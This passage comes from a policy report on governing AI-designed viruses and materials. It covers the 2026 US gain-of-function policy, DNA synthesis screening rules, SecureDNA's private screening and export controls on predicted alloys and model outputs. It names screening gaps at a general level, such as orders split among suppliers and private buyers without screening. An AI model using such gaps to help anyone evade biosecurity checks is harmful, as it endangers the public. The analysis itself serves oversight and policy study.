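The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If it meets both conditions, no federal agency may fund it, in the United States or abroad. The policy separately bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or by listed institutions and people outside the United States.

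Borderline work, which the policy calls *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, goes to a new review body that serves all the funding agencies. Its members are officials and experts in fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement. They should normally send the funding agency a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the project is urgent for national security or a declared emergency, and the agency then makes the decision. The policy calls this body independent, and its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and it reviews their grants. Bloomfield and colleagues had wanted Congress to create their Pathogen Data Board to avoid this problem.

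Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a project unexpectedly turns dangerous, the lead scientist must stop it and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails even to recognize the danger can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

### Judging consequences instead of checking a list

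The policy replaces four earlier documents. The 2012 policy, which followed the H5N1 dispute, required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins. In 2014 the government required universities and other institutions to do the same for their own projects. Guidance from 2017 added an extra review before agencies funded work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The 2024 policy combined these rules into one policy covering two categories of research. It also barred federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

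According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, those frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one looks at what the research could lead to. This suits AI designs better because a newly designed virus may not be on any list, just as a new toxic molecule can fall outside the chemical weapons schedules. The drawback is that somebody has to judge each case.

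The AI-designed phages show how much now depends on that judgement. The policy defines a biological agent as, among other things, a microorganism that can harm any living organism. Read literally, that includes phages, because they kill bacteria. Phages that overcome bacterial resistance have arguably changed which hosts they infect, and such a change is one of the seven outcomes. Only the second condition, serious consequences for society, clearly keeps such work outside the ban. Most reviewers would probably judge this case correctly, but a lot of research on animal viruses will be harder to judge.

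Scientists object mainly to this vagueness. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some who favour tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that he thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

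The pause that began in 2025 gives some support to the worry about strictness. According to 虎嗅网, it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies. Neither seems to be among the most likely sources of a catastrophe, although the agencies chose which projects to stop under the older, shorter definition.

Other critics object to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology said that closing such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026),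 the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Another consultant, Vangie Dennis, was more favourable and described the policy as an attempt to balance scientific progress with public safety.

The government argues that some experiments have risks that outweigh their benefits, wherever scientists do them. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave three principles in a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable for how they do research. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also stresses that every scientist shares this responsibility.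 The policy does not ban developing vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and it tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to them against the harm it could do.

These reasons support a ban, but they don't answer the complaint about vagueness. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a bad outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", not merely think it technically possible. But two experts could agree on every fact about an experiment and still disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial.

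Guidance from the agencies might narrow such disagreements. Counting from 20 July, the agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Other departments had to list the entities of concern by 17 November too. It is unclear whether the government met either deadline. There is some reason for doubt, because the White House missed the same executive order's 90-day deadline for new DNA-screening rules by 15 months.

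NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that accompanied the policy, keeps the flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review body exist, so a delay would hold up the scientists whose work has stopped. The policy also contradicts itself slightly about the timetable, since one passage gives departments 180 days for their guidance and another gives funding agencies 120. An agency that missed the November date could cite the longer period, which ends on 16 January 2027. Institutions must set up their own review committees, name a contact for this kind of research and establish rules for spotting it by that same January date. If the guidance comes late, they will have to do much of this before they know what standards the agencies expect.

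### The in silico clause

The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify an agent in a way that would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the idea came from work done on a computer. But "purely computational" research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern".

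Research that is not prohibited is not necessarily exempt from the rules. The U.S. government counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and everyone who applies for federal life sciences funding must evaluate the proposed work and attest to the result. An applicant who designs viruses only on a computer would therefore still have to make the attestation.

It is less clear whether she could ever have to go before the review body. The paragraph suggests that review starts with a plan to make something, and the definitions cover research "with a biological agent", which a sequence in a file presumably isn't. But the policy never explicitly excludes computation from the definition of *potential* dangerous research, so a cautious university might send such a project for review anyway.

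The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the work, not on how hazardous the design is. A federal grant could pay an American team to design a dangerous virus on a computer, but could not pay a listed foreign institute to model a harmless one. This keeps American money from listed institutions, but they can still download any designs the American team posts.

The clause also creates a group, convened by the White House science office, to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. The policy gives the group no power to approve or stop anything, though Nextgov described it as an oversight body that will review how people use the technology.

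There are decent reasons for treating computation leniently. A virus in a file can't escape from a laboratory, and fear of laboratory accidents caused much of the pressure for the ban. Most computed designs also fail when somebody makes them, and researchers use the same software to design vaccines and drugs. The administration wants more of this work because biotechnology is a priority of its Genesis Mission, a programme it launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

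These reasons address the risk of accidents better than the risk of misuse. The administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. Published designs become more useful to such people as the designs become more reliable. If most designs worked on the first attempt, the file would already contain most of what made the virus dangerous, and a rule that applied only from the laboratory stage would come late.

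### Publishing the result

The policy suggests steps for journals but does not require them. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters, the authors must describe the precautions they took and how their institution reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Sequences that scientists post on their own websites get no editorial review.

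The government has more control over laboratory projects that have gone through the review body, because the scientist must follow a *risk mitigation plan* as a condition of the grant. The plan can limit information sharing or require the scientist to alert publishers before submitting a manuscript. A funder can now set the terms of publication before the first experiment, whereas in December 2011 officials could only ask the flu researchers to hold back details of work they had already finished. A project done entirely on a computer would usually have no such plan.

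Institutions that receive federal funds also have a general duty to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of life sciences research. The policy doesn't explain how to decide which information this covers.

The policy doesn't prohibit computed designs, which consist only of information, even though information can count as a harm under its definition. The "significant negative societal consequences" it describes can include an information hazard, a term it doesn't explain. An experiment could therefore lose federal funding because of what its results would teach people, even if the laboratory was perfectly safe.

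A team that alters viruses in a secure laboratory to study what helps an animal virus infect a new species could lose its funding because its paper would be an information hazard. Another team could predict the same answer with an AI model, publish it and keep its funding. This difference in treatment is partly defensible, since a result confirmed in the laboratory is more useful to an attacker than a prediction that may be wrong. But how much more useful depends on how often the predictions fail, and the policy treats the difference as fixed.

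### One design in four stages

Suppose vaccine researchers at an American university use a genome model to redesign a livestock virus. They want a weakened strain, but the model predicts that one of the designs could infect a second species.

Nobody outside the university has to review this work while it is only a calculation. If the project has federal funding, the lead scientist must have attested that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research and must keep checking as it goes on. The university must also compare all its life sciences research with the definitions. The company that supplies the genome model may voluntarily refuse certain requests. If a business with no federal funding did the same calculation, the government would only "strongly encourage" it to arrange similar oversight and warn that failing to do so could affect its chances of federal funding later.

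The team then wants to post the design online. No federal reviewer has to see it first, but the university must consider whether the file would compromise national security. Export rules, which the policy leaves unchanged, may also apply. Any further review depends on the journal or preprint server. This is the least supervised of the four stages and the hardest to reverse, because anyone with private money can then try to make the virus.

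The serious review begins when the scientist applies for a federal grant to make the virus. A change in which species a virus infects is one of the seven outcomes, so she would probably have to declare the project as potentially dangerous. She and a university committee of at least five qualified members write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they write a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which go to the federal review body. The plan has to ensure that the work never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, so the reviewers can't approve a dangerous version in return for better security. They might well tell her to drop the design that could infect the second species.

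If the agency turns a researcher down, she can look for a private funder. If her university takes federal money for other research, it would have to report the project to the government once a year. The U.S. government encourages universities to stop such work but doesn't require them to. An interagency group is to explore rules for privately funded research, but according to the policy, a full ban would need legislation.

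Universities that the NIH supports must also follow separate biosafety rules for work with synthetic DNA, whoever funds the project. These rules require a registered biosafety committee. In August, NIH (2026) released a draft replacement that would extend the rules to unmodified human pathogens and toxins. Like the current rules, the draft covers only laboratory work, so it would not bring the first two stages under review.

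Finally, when somebody orders the DNA, a supplier that screens its orders will check the customer and compare the sequence with known hazards. It won't know whether the federal reviewers approved the project, since the policy doesn't require anyone to tell it. Many buyers can still choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

### Federal rules on DNA orders

The government has taken a long time to make this last check compulsory. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal funding. Johns Hopkins's Center for Health Security explains that under the resulting 2024 framework, suppliers were to use software of their choice to compare each stretch of 200 *nucleotides*, the letters of DNA, with sequences of concern.

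Executive Order 14292 told the White House science office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking in a letter whether a replacement existed. In a June 2026 letter published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, former officials and technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory.

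The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop machines that print them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

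The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the software and maintain the list of sequences of concern. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, notes that under the 2024 framework the government mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. An institution that breaks the new rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules come in gradually and take full effect in October 2027.

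According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He had thought the attention to screening flaws distracted from state weapons programmes. He doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but warned that a buyer could still divide an order among several suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers desktop machines only if they are newly sold. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old machines but don't have to. Scientists can also alter DNA in many ways that don't involve ordering it.

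The largest gap is in sales to private buyers. A supplier that serves both universities and companies may screen everybody, if only because that is simpler. But NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Screening is therefore weakest for privately funded projects, where the July policy is also weakest, because these projects need neither a federal review nor a certified supplier.

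### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Congress could close this gap. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* that the bill would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Suppliers would also face audits. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

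The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. As of 12 November, neither it nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It also suggests that NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences in particular. Major American DNA makers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market. Firms that already pay for screening have reason to support such a law, because they compete with firms that don't.

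A US law would not bind a supplier that sells only in other countries. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that rules for access to the American market could give foreign suppliers a commercial reason to screen, without a treaty. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. The endorsements from large suppliers are a reason to take this warning seriously.

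### Screening against a hidden list

The list of hazards that screening requires can itself be hazardous. Much of it comes from published genomes, but a complete list would single out the dangerous parts and show an attacker what the software doesn't look for. The risk is greater if the list includes predicted variants that nobody has published. Customers such as drug companies may also not want an outside screening service to read their orders.

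Cryptography can largely solve both problems. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that Esvelt helped to start, offers free screening. In rough outline, the DNA maker's software cuts an order into short pieces. For each piece $x$, it computes $H(x)$, a scrambled value that anyone can calculate, then picks a random number $r$ and sends only $H(x)^r$ to the screening service, which can't recover the piece from it. The service raises this value to the power of a secret key $k$ and returns $H(x)^{rk}$. The DNA maker's software then removes $r$, which leaves $H(x)^k$.

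The hazard database stores only $H(h)^k$ for each hazardous piece $h$. If a value computed from the order matches a stored value, the order contains something on the list. The DNA maker never sees the readable list, and the service never sees the order. Several servers can each hold part of the key, so a thief who broke into one could not unscramble anything.

This is close to what Shevlane meant by structured access, since people can use the list without having a copy of it. Most discoveries can't be used this way, but a hazard list can because its users only need a yes or no answer.

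Someone who could submit unlimited queries could work out what is on the list by trial and error, so the service has to identify its users and limit their queries. The scrambled values also match only if the pieces are identical, so SecureDNA adds predicted variants of known hazards to the list. But an AI model may produce a design that nobody predicted, and Microsoft's study found that even software that looks for similar sequences missed many redesigned toxins.

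Outsiders can't check a hidden list for mistakes. A harmless sequence on it might delay legitimate orders for years, and a hazard missing from it might go unnoticed until someone misused it. Independent testers could find some of these errors by placing trial orders, much as NIST plans to test screening software.

Similar methods might help detect orders that a buyer splits among several suppliers. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would require suppliers to support detecting such orders in ways that protect customers' privacy. In principle, suppliers could compare scrambled pieces of their orders and find those that fit together, without revealing to one another what their customers had bought. This would work only if nearly all suppliers took part, and the November policy does not require those that sell only to private buyers to do so.

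## Predicted crystals and export controls on materials

Governments also keep lists of sensitive materials that help determine which goods, software and technical knowledge need an export licence. Unlike the DNA hazard lists, these are public. When Google DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of AI-predicted crystals online in 2023, its announcement did not mention checking them against any such list. DeepMind would have had little reason to check under US rules, because published information is generally exempt from these controls.

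### The crystals that DeepMind released

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, November 2023) introduced GNoME, the AI tool that made the predictions. GNoME generated candidate crystals, some by altering known ones and others from chemical formulas, and predicted how stable each would be. A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. A slower physics calculation checked the promising candidates, and the results were added to GNoME's training data.

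GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with earlier discoveries. About 380,000 still looked stable when the team also compared the new crystals with one another. DeepMind released the structures of these, and Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, added them to the Materials Project, an open database. DeepMind did not offer the other 1.8 million or so in the announcement.

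DeepMind picked the crystals that laboratories had the best chance of making and using. Its announcement discusses batteries, superconductors and solar panels, but doesn't mention a hazard or export review. Someone may still have carried one out, since companies don't always publicize such checks.

The public file has grown since then because DeepMind loosened its definition of stability. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, counted 554,054 entries. Aduru also examined 139,541 entries for which DeepMind had published a second kind of energy calculation, and about 13% lost their "stable" label under the second method. The share was 4% for one group of metallic compounds and 31% for one group of oxides. Because both methods are calculations, the comparison shows which predictions depend on the method,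 but not which are wrong.

As evidence that the predictions matched reality, DeepMind reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. But this figure doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

### A-Lab's disputed discoveries

On the same day, a team at Berkeley Lab published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that planned recipes, made inorganic powders and interpreted the results. The paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, having chosen the targets partly by using GNoME.

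Chemistry World (2024) reported that Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was *compositional disorder*. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions more or less at random, but the predictions gave each element its own fixed position. About two thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of known disordered compounds. Palgrave also said that the software had analysed the X-ray measurements at the level of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already answered an earlier version of the criticism by saying that a human could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

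Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* in 2026. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that the X-ray data could not conclusively identify, which left 36 successes from 57 targets. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The correction leaves A-Lab with a respectable record of synthesizing materials but a much weaker record of discovering new ones.

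Later tests suggest the problem goes well beyond one laboratory. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. Six formed a structure that at least one database had predicted, and two of those six were already known. Ten came out disordered, and most of the rest separated into mixtures. Results vary widely with the chemistry. The paper cites an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood family, and another that made none of 15.

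*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) summarizes Cheetham and Seshadri's argument that many of GNoME's proposals are trivial variants of known materials or chemically implausible.

None of this has slowed the predictions. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) covers 14.6 million structures and 140 properties. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that prediction outpaces laboratory synthesis by orders of magnitude, and that published recipes often omit important details. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that people should judge robotic laboratories by how well their records support their claims rather than by their speed. The shortage of good recipes is a safeguard against misuse,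 much like the laboratory skill still needed to make a toxic molecule designed on a computer.

### Controlled materials and controlled knowledge

Governments restrict some materials because they are useful in weapons, aircraft or nuclear equipment. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List of dual-use items, and the State Department has separate rules for arms.

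The Commerce list defines some materials by composition, such as alloys that are more than half beryllium by weight, and others by performance. One entry, reprinted on the trade-rules website CustomsMobile, covers fibres that meet a minimum stiffness and have a specific tensile strength of at least 76,200 metres. Specific tensile strength is the length at which a hanging fibre would snap under its own weight.

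Performance thresholds suit AI discoveries well because they cover a strong new material even if nobody had imagined it when officials wrote the list. A new poison, by contrast, can fall just outside the chemical weapons schedules. Officials can also add entries quickly. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed immediate controls on quantum computers, related materials and some aerospace technology.

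The list controls materials and the technology for making them under separate entries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List*, "metals" and "alloys" in one group of entries cover physical metal in crude and semi-fabricated forms. Another entry, 1E001, covers technology for developing or producing listed materials, as CustomsMobile also shows. The US rules, like the EU regulation, define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and their definition of development includes design research and design concepts.

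The deemed-export rule, which complicated the sharing of the H5N1 papers, applies to this knowledge too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency as the destination. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15*, a release can be a conversation, a written exchange, or an inspection of an object that reveals the technology.

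### The exclusions for published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions remove most academic science from these rules. The first covers published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is sending a manuscript or dataset to a journal at home or abroad, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. (The Dutch government, by contrast, demanded a licence for Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that published information needs no licence, apart from some encryption software.

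The second exclusion, § 734.8, covers technology that arises from *fundamental research* and that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion applies before publication, so a foreign student can work on the results. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending the exclusion.

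As in the H5N1 case, a decision to restrict a result ends the exclusion, and a note to § 734.8 makes clear that this applies to companies as well as researchers. Someone then has to check whether sharing the result requires a licence, which depends on the list entry, the destination and the recipient.

The exclusions also apply only to information. *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, guidance for staff at Berkeley Lab, where A-Lab is based, says that the research exclusion covers only technical data, not everything the laboratory does. Even if A-Lab can share its data freely, it still has to check its powders against export controls before sending them abroad.

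### One alloy as a file, a database entry and a sample

Suppose an American company's AI model proposes an aluminium alloy and predicts a tensile strength of 500 megapascals (MPa), which measures how hard one can pull the metal before it breaks. Entry 1C202 of the Commerce list covers aluminium alloys capable of 460 MPa or more at 20°C, in tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 mm across. The prediction is over the threshold, but it may be wrong. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 MPa, the real alloy has about a 79% chance of reaching 460 MPa:

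$$P(\text{strength} \geq 460) = P\left(Z \geq \frac{460-500}{50}\right) = P(Z \geq -0.8) \approx 0.79$$

Here $Z$ is the error in standard deviations. The calculation assumes that somebody can make the alloy as designed. If only six predictions in 34 succeeded, as in the tests by Di Gianluca and colleagues, the chance would fall to about 14%. Those tests involved other kinds of compounds, so the 14% figure is only a rough guide.

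At first the company keeps the prediction in a private file. Because it treats the result as proprietary, the research exclusion no longer applies. If the file counts as technology, emailing it to a colleague abroad is an export, and showing it to an engineer in the same office who is on a work visa is a deemed export. The company may need a licence for either. A university team that planned to publish the same file, and was free to do so, could show it to the same engineer without a licence.

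Next the company posts the alloy's composition and predicted strength in an open database. The entry is now published, so the regulations do not cover it, whether or not it counted as technology before. Engineers in any country can download it, including those to whom the company could not lawfully have sent the private file.

Finally, a laboratory makes the alloy. Publishing the prediction doesn't exempt the metal from control, because the exclusion covers only information. The laboratory can now measure the alloy's strength instead of relying on the prediction. A cylinder 80 mm across that reaches 480 MPa meets the control entry, and the company would need to check whether its destination requires a licence. A cylinder that reaches only 440 MPa does not meet the entry, and neither does a test piece 10 mm across, however strong. Letting a foreign visitor look at the bar is probably not an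 export, since its appearance reveals nothing about how to make it.

A prediction is easiest to control while nobody knows whether it is right, but export controls cover the metal only later, when the prediction may already be widely available online.

### Whether an untested prediction is technology

The private file is the hardest of the three to classify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that AI outputs can clearly be subject to export controls, because the definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. Since "development" includes design research, information can also be controlled long before there is a product. An alloy's exact proportions, for example, would give a foreign engineer a good place to start.

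However, information is technology only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If the alloy turns out to reach only 440 MPa, it is not a controlled item, and the file does not meet this test. Even a correct composition may not be enough, because the strength of an aluminium alloy depends heavily on how it is heated, cooled and worked. The list's General Technology Note also narrows the control to information that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed performance. The regulations don't specify how this applies to an untested prediction, and Just Security found no authoritative guidance on AI outputs from either agency.

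Whether a file counts as "technology" under export controls probably depends largely on how complete it is. A file that contains the composition, the heat treatment and a set of test results very likely does. One row in a table of half a million predicted crystals, with no recipe and no measured property, is much less likely to count. Most of GNoME's release consisted of such rows. As databases add more predicted properties and robotic laboratories add working recipes, the entries will become more like the complete file.

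A test can also affect whether a file seems to need an export licence, even though the file itself hasn't changed. Suppose the company emails its prediction to a partner abroad in March, and in June the partner makes the alloy and measures 480 MPa. The email now looks much more like an unlicensed export than it did in March. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so good faith might not be a defence.

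A company in doubt can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify an item or give an opinion. This is practical for one alloy but not for a database of 380,000 predicted crystals. Just Security estimates that a typical determination takes hours of expert work, and at two hours each, the whole database would take one person about 380 years. Software could quickly discard most of the crystals, since few come close to a listed threshold, but only if the database includes the property that the threshold measures.

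### Publishing everything or sharing with a few

For materials, as for the H5N1 papers, these rules make it simpler to publish a discovery openly than to share it selectively. A scientist who shared a sensitive alloy design with 20 vetted experts might need a licence for each foreign reader, but she would not need one to post the design publicly.

An access scheme like the one for Microsoft's toxin data would not count as publication either, because approved readers promise not to pass the files on, and information is published only if the public can share it freely. A materials database that required the same promise would be safer but would lose the exclusion. Under § 734.8, however, research that a team voluntarily submits for US government review still counts as intended for publication when the team releases it in line with the result. This helps a team that wants the government's opinion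 before going public, but it doesn't obviously help one that wants to restrict access permanently.

Exempting published information makes sense because controlling what everyone can already read would be futile, and most science depends on open exchange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the exemption reflects constitutional protection for free access to information. But these arguments don't explain why the law should make it harder to share something with a few people than with everyone.

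The government makes an exception for computer files that let a machine make a gun or its frame, which stay under control even after someone posts them online. An equivalent exception for materials might cover complete, machine-readable recipes for a few listed alloys, which robotic laboratories could follow directly. An exception for predictions alone would be harder to justify, because so few of them work.

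Funders can also delay or limit publication through the terms of a grant, whether or not the result counts as technology under export rules. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) considered a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The export rules did not apply to the paper, but the scientist could still face penalties for breaking the terms of the grant.

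The public exclusions are also narrower under the State Department's arms rules. Information has to reach the public through particular channels, so a result that is not controlled under the Commerce rules may still be controlled as arms data. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* notes that datasets containing simulation results can count as technical data under the arms rules if the simulations used controlled military scenarios. A result is therefore not exempt just because it came only from a computer.

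### AI answers as exports

GNoME's makers ran it themselves and chose what to post. But a customer using a commercial AI model may ask for a material and get an answer that nobody at the company has read. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled arms data in at least one category. The institute did not name the categories, to avoid giving people a guide, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct.

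Such an answer may not qualify as published, even if the model learned from public documents. It can combine scattered facts into something that no document contained, and it goes to one customer rather than to the public. The customer could presumably post it afterwards, but any export would already have happened.

It is also unclear who the exporter would be. Just Security argues that it should usually be the company that runs the model, because that company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 ruling that suggests the opposite, which held that a firm renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that customers create with it. That ruling fits a chemist who rents computers to run her own calculations better than one who asks a model to find a stronger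 alloy. When the model supplies most of the ideas, it is harder to describe the company as only a supplier of machines.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. The order concerned the models, but it led lawyers to ask whether a model's answer counts as an export.

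Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) said that the definition of technology arguably includes dangerous outputs, though it was far from clear that using a model remotely was an export. The Harvard Law Review essay agreed that treating each output as technology would avoid one difficulty, because the company obviously releases an answer to the person who receives it. But the order restricted access to whole models, and users have at most potential access to answers that don't exist yet, which the Commerce Department has said is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that the order, read broadly, could cover any service that gives foreigners AI outputs.

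Under the narrower reading, the rules would apply to particular answers, such as a tested recipe for a listed alloy, while under the broader one a developer could need a licence before a foreign chemist asked the model anything. The narrower reading fits the wording of the rules better, but the developer would have to recognize a controlled answer as the model writes it and know the nationality of the person asking.

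Laboratories that use AI internally can manage this problem more easily because they know who their staff are. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence firms already use. These plans include staff screening, training, limits on access and records of who saw what. An autonomous laboratory would have to apply its plan to results as they arrived, because a recipe that appeared on a shared screen could otherwise become a deemed export within hours.

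### China's controls on materials technology

China's controls also separate goods from know-how, but they concentrate on industries in which Chinese companies lead. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Since December 2023 it has banned the export of methods for making certain rare-earth magnets, which electric motors and many weapons need. In July 2025 it began requiring permission to export methods for making some battery materials.

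The commerce ministry went further in October 2025 and issued a notice requiring licences to export technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets from them. Like the US rules, the notice exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain. It also appears to have penalised publishing controlled technology without permission, which would prevent people from avoiding the controls by publishing, as American law allows. In November 2025 China suspended the notice for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

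The United States and China would probably treat a predicted crystal similarly. A bare structure for a new rare-earth magnet looks more like basic research than like a method of production, and Chinese scientists can download GNoME's predictions as easily as anyone else. The two countries' treatment would differ once a laboratory had worked out how to make the magnet. An American university could generally publish the recipe without an export licence, while a Chinese one might first have to ask whether the recipe was a controlled process. Part of China's purpose is to protect an industrial lead, so it could restrict a recipe because it is valuable, even if the recipe is no more dangerous than the magnets already on sale.

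## Patents, secrecy orders and trade secrets

Companies can also protect a valuable discovery by patenting it, which means publishing it. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. In return, the owner must describe the invention in enough detail that a skilled person in the field could make and use it without undue experimentation.

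Shevlane's structured access lets people use a model without seeing its inner workings. A patent does the reverse, since anyone may read how the invention works but only the owner and its licensees may use it. This restriction deters competitors, who have assets to lose in a lawsuit. It does not protect against someone who wants to make a poison, because a person willing to commit that crime will not be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

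### One molecule from filing to grant

Suppose an American company uses an AI model to design a drug molecule and files a US patent application on 1 December 2026. The application gives the molecule's structure, a way to make it and some early test results.

| Date | Stage | Who can read the application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Filing | The company, its lawyers and the patent office, plus defence agencies if the office refers it to them |
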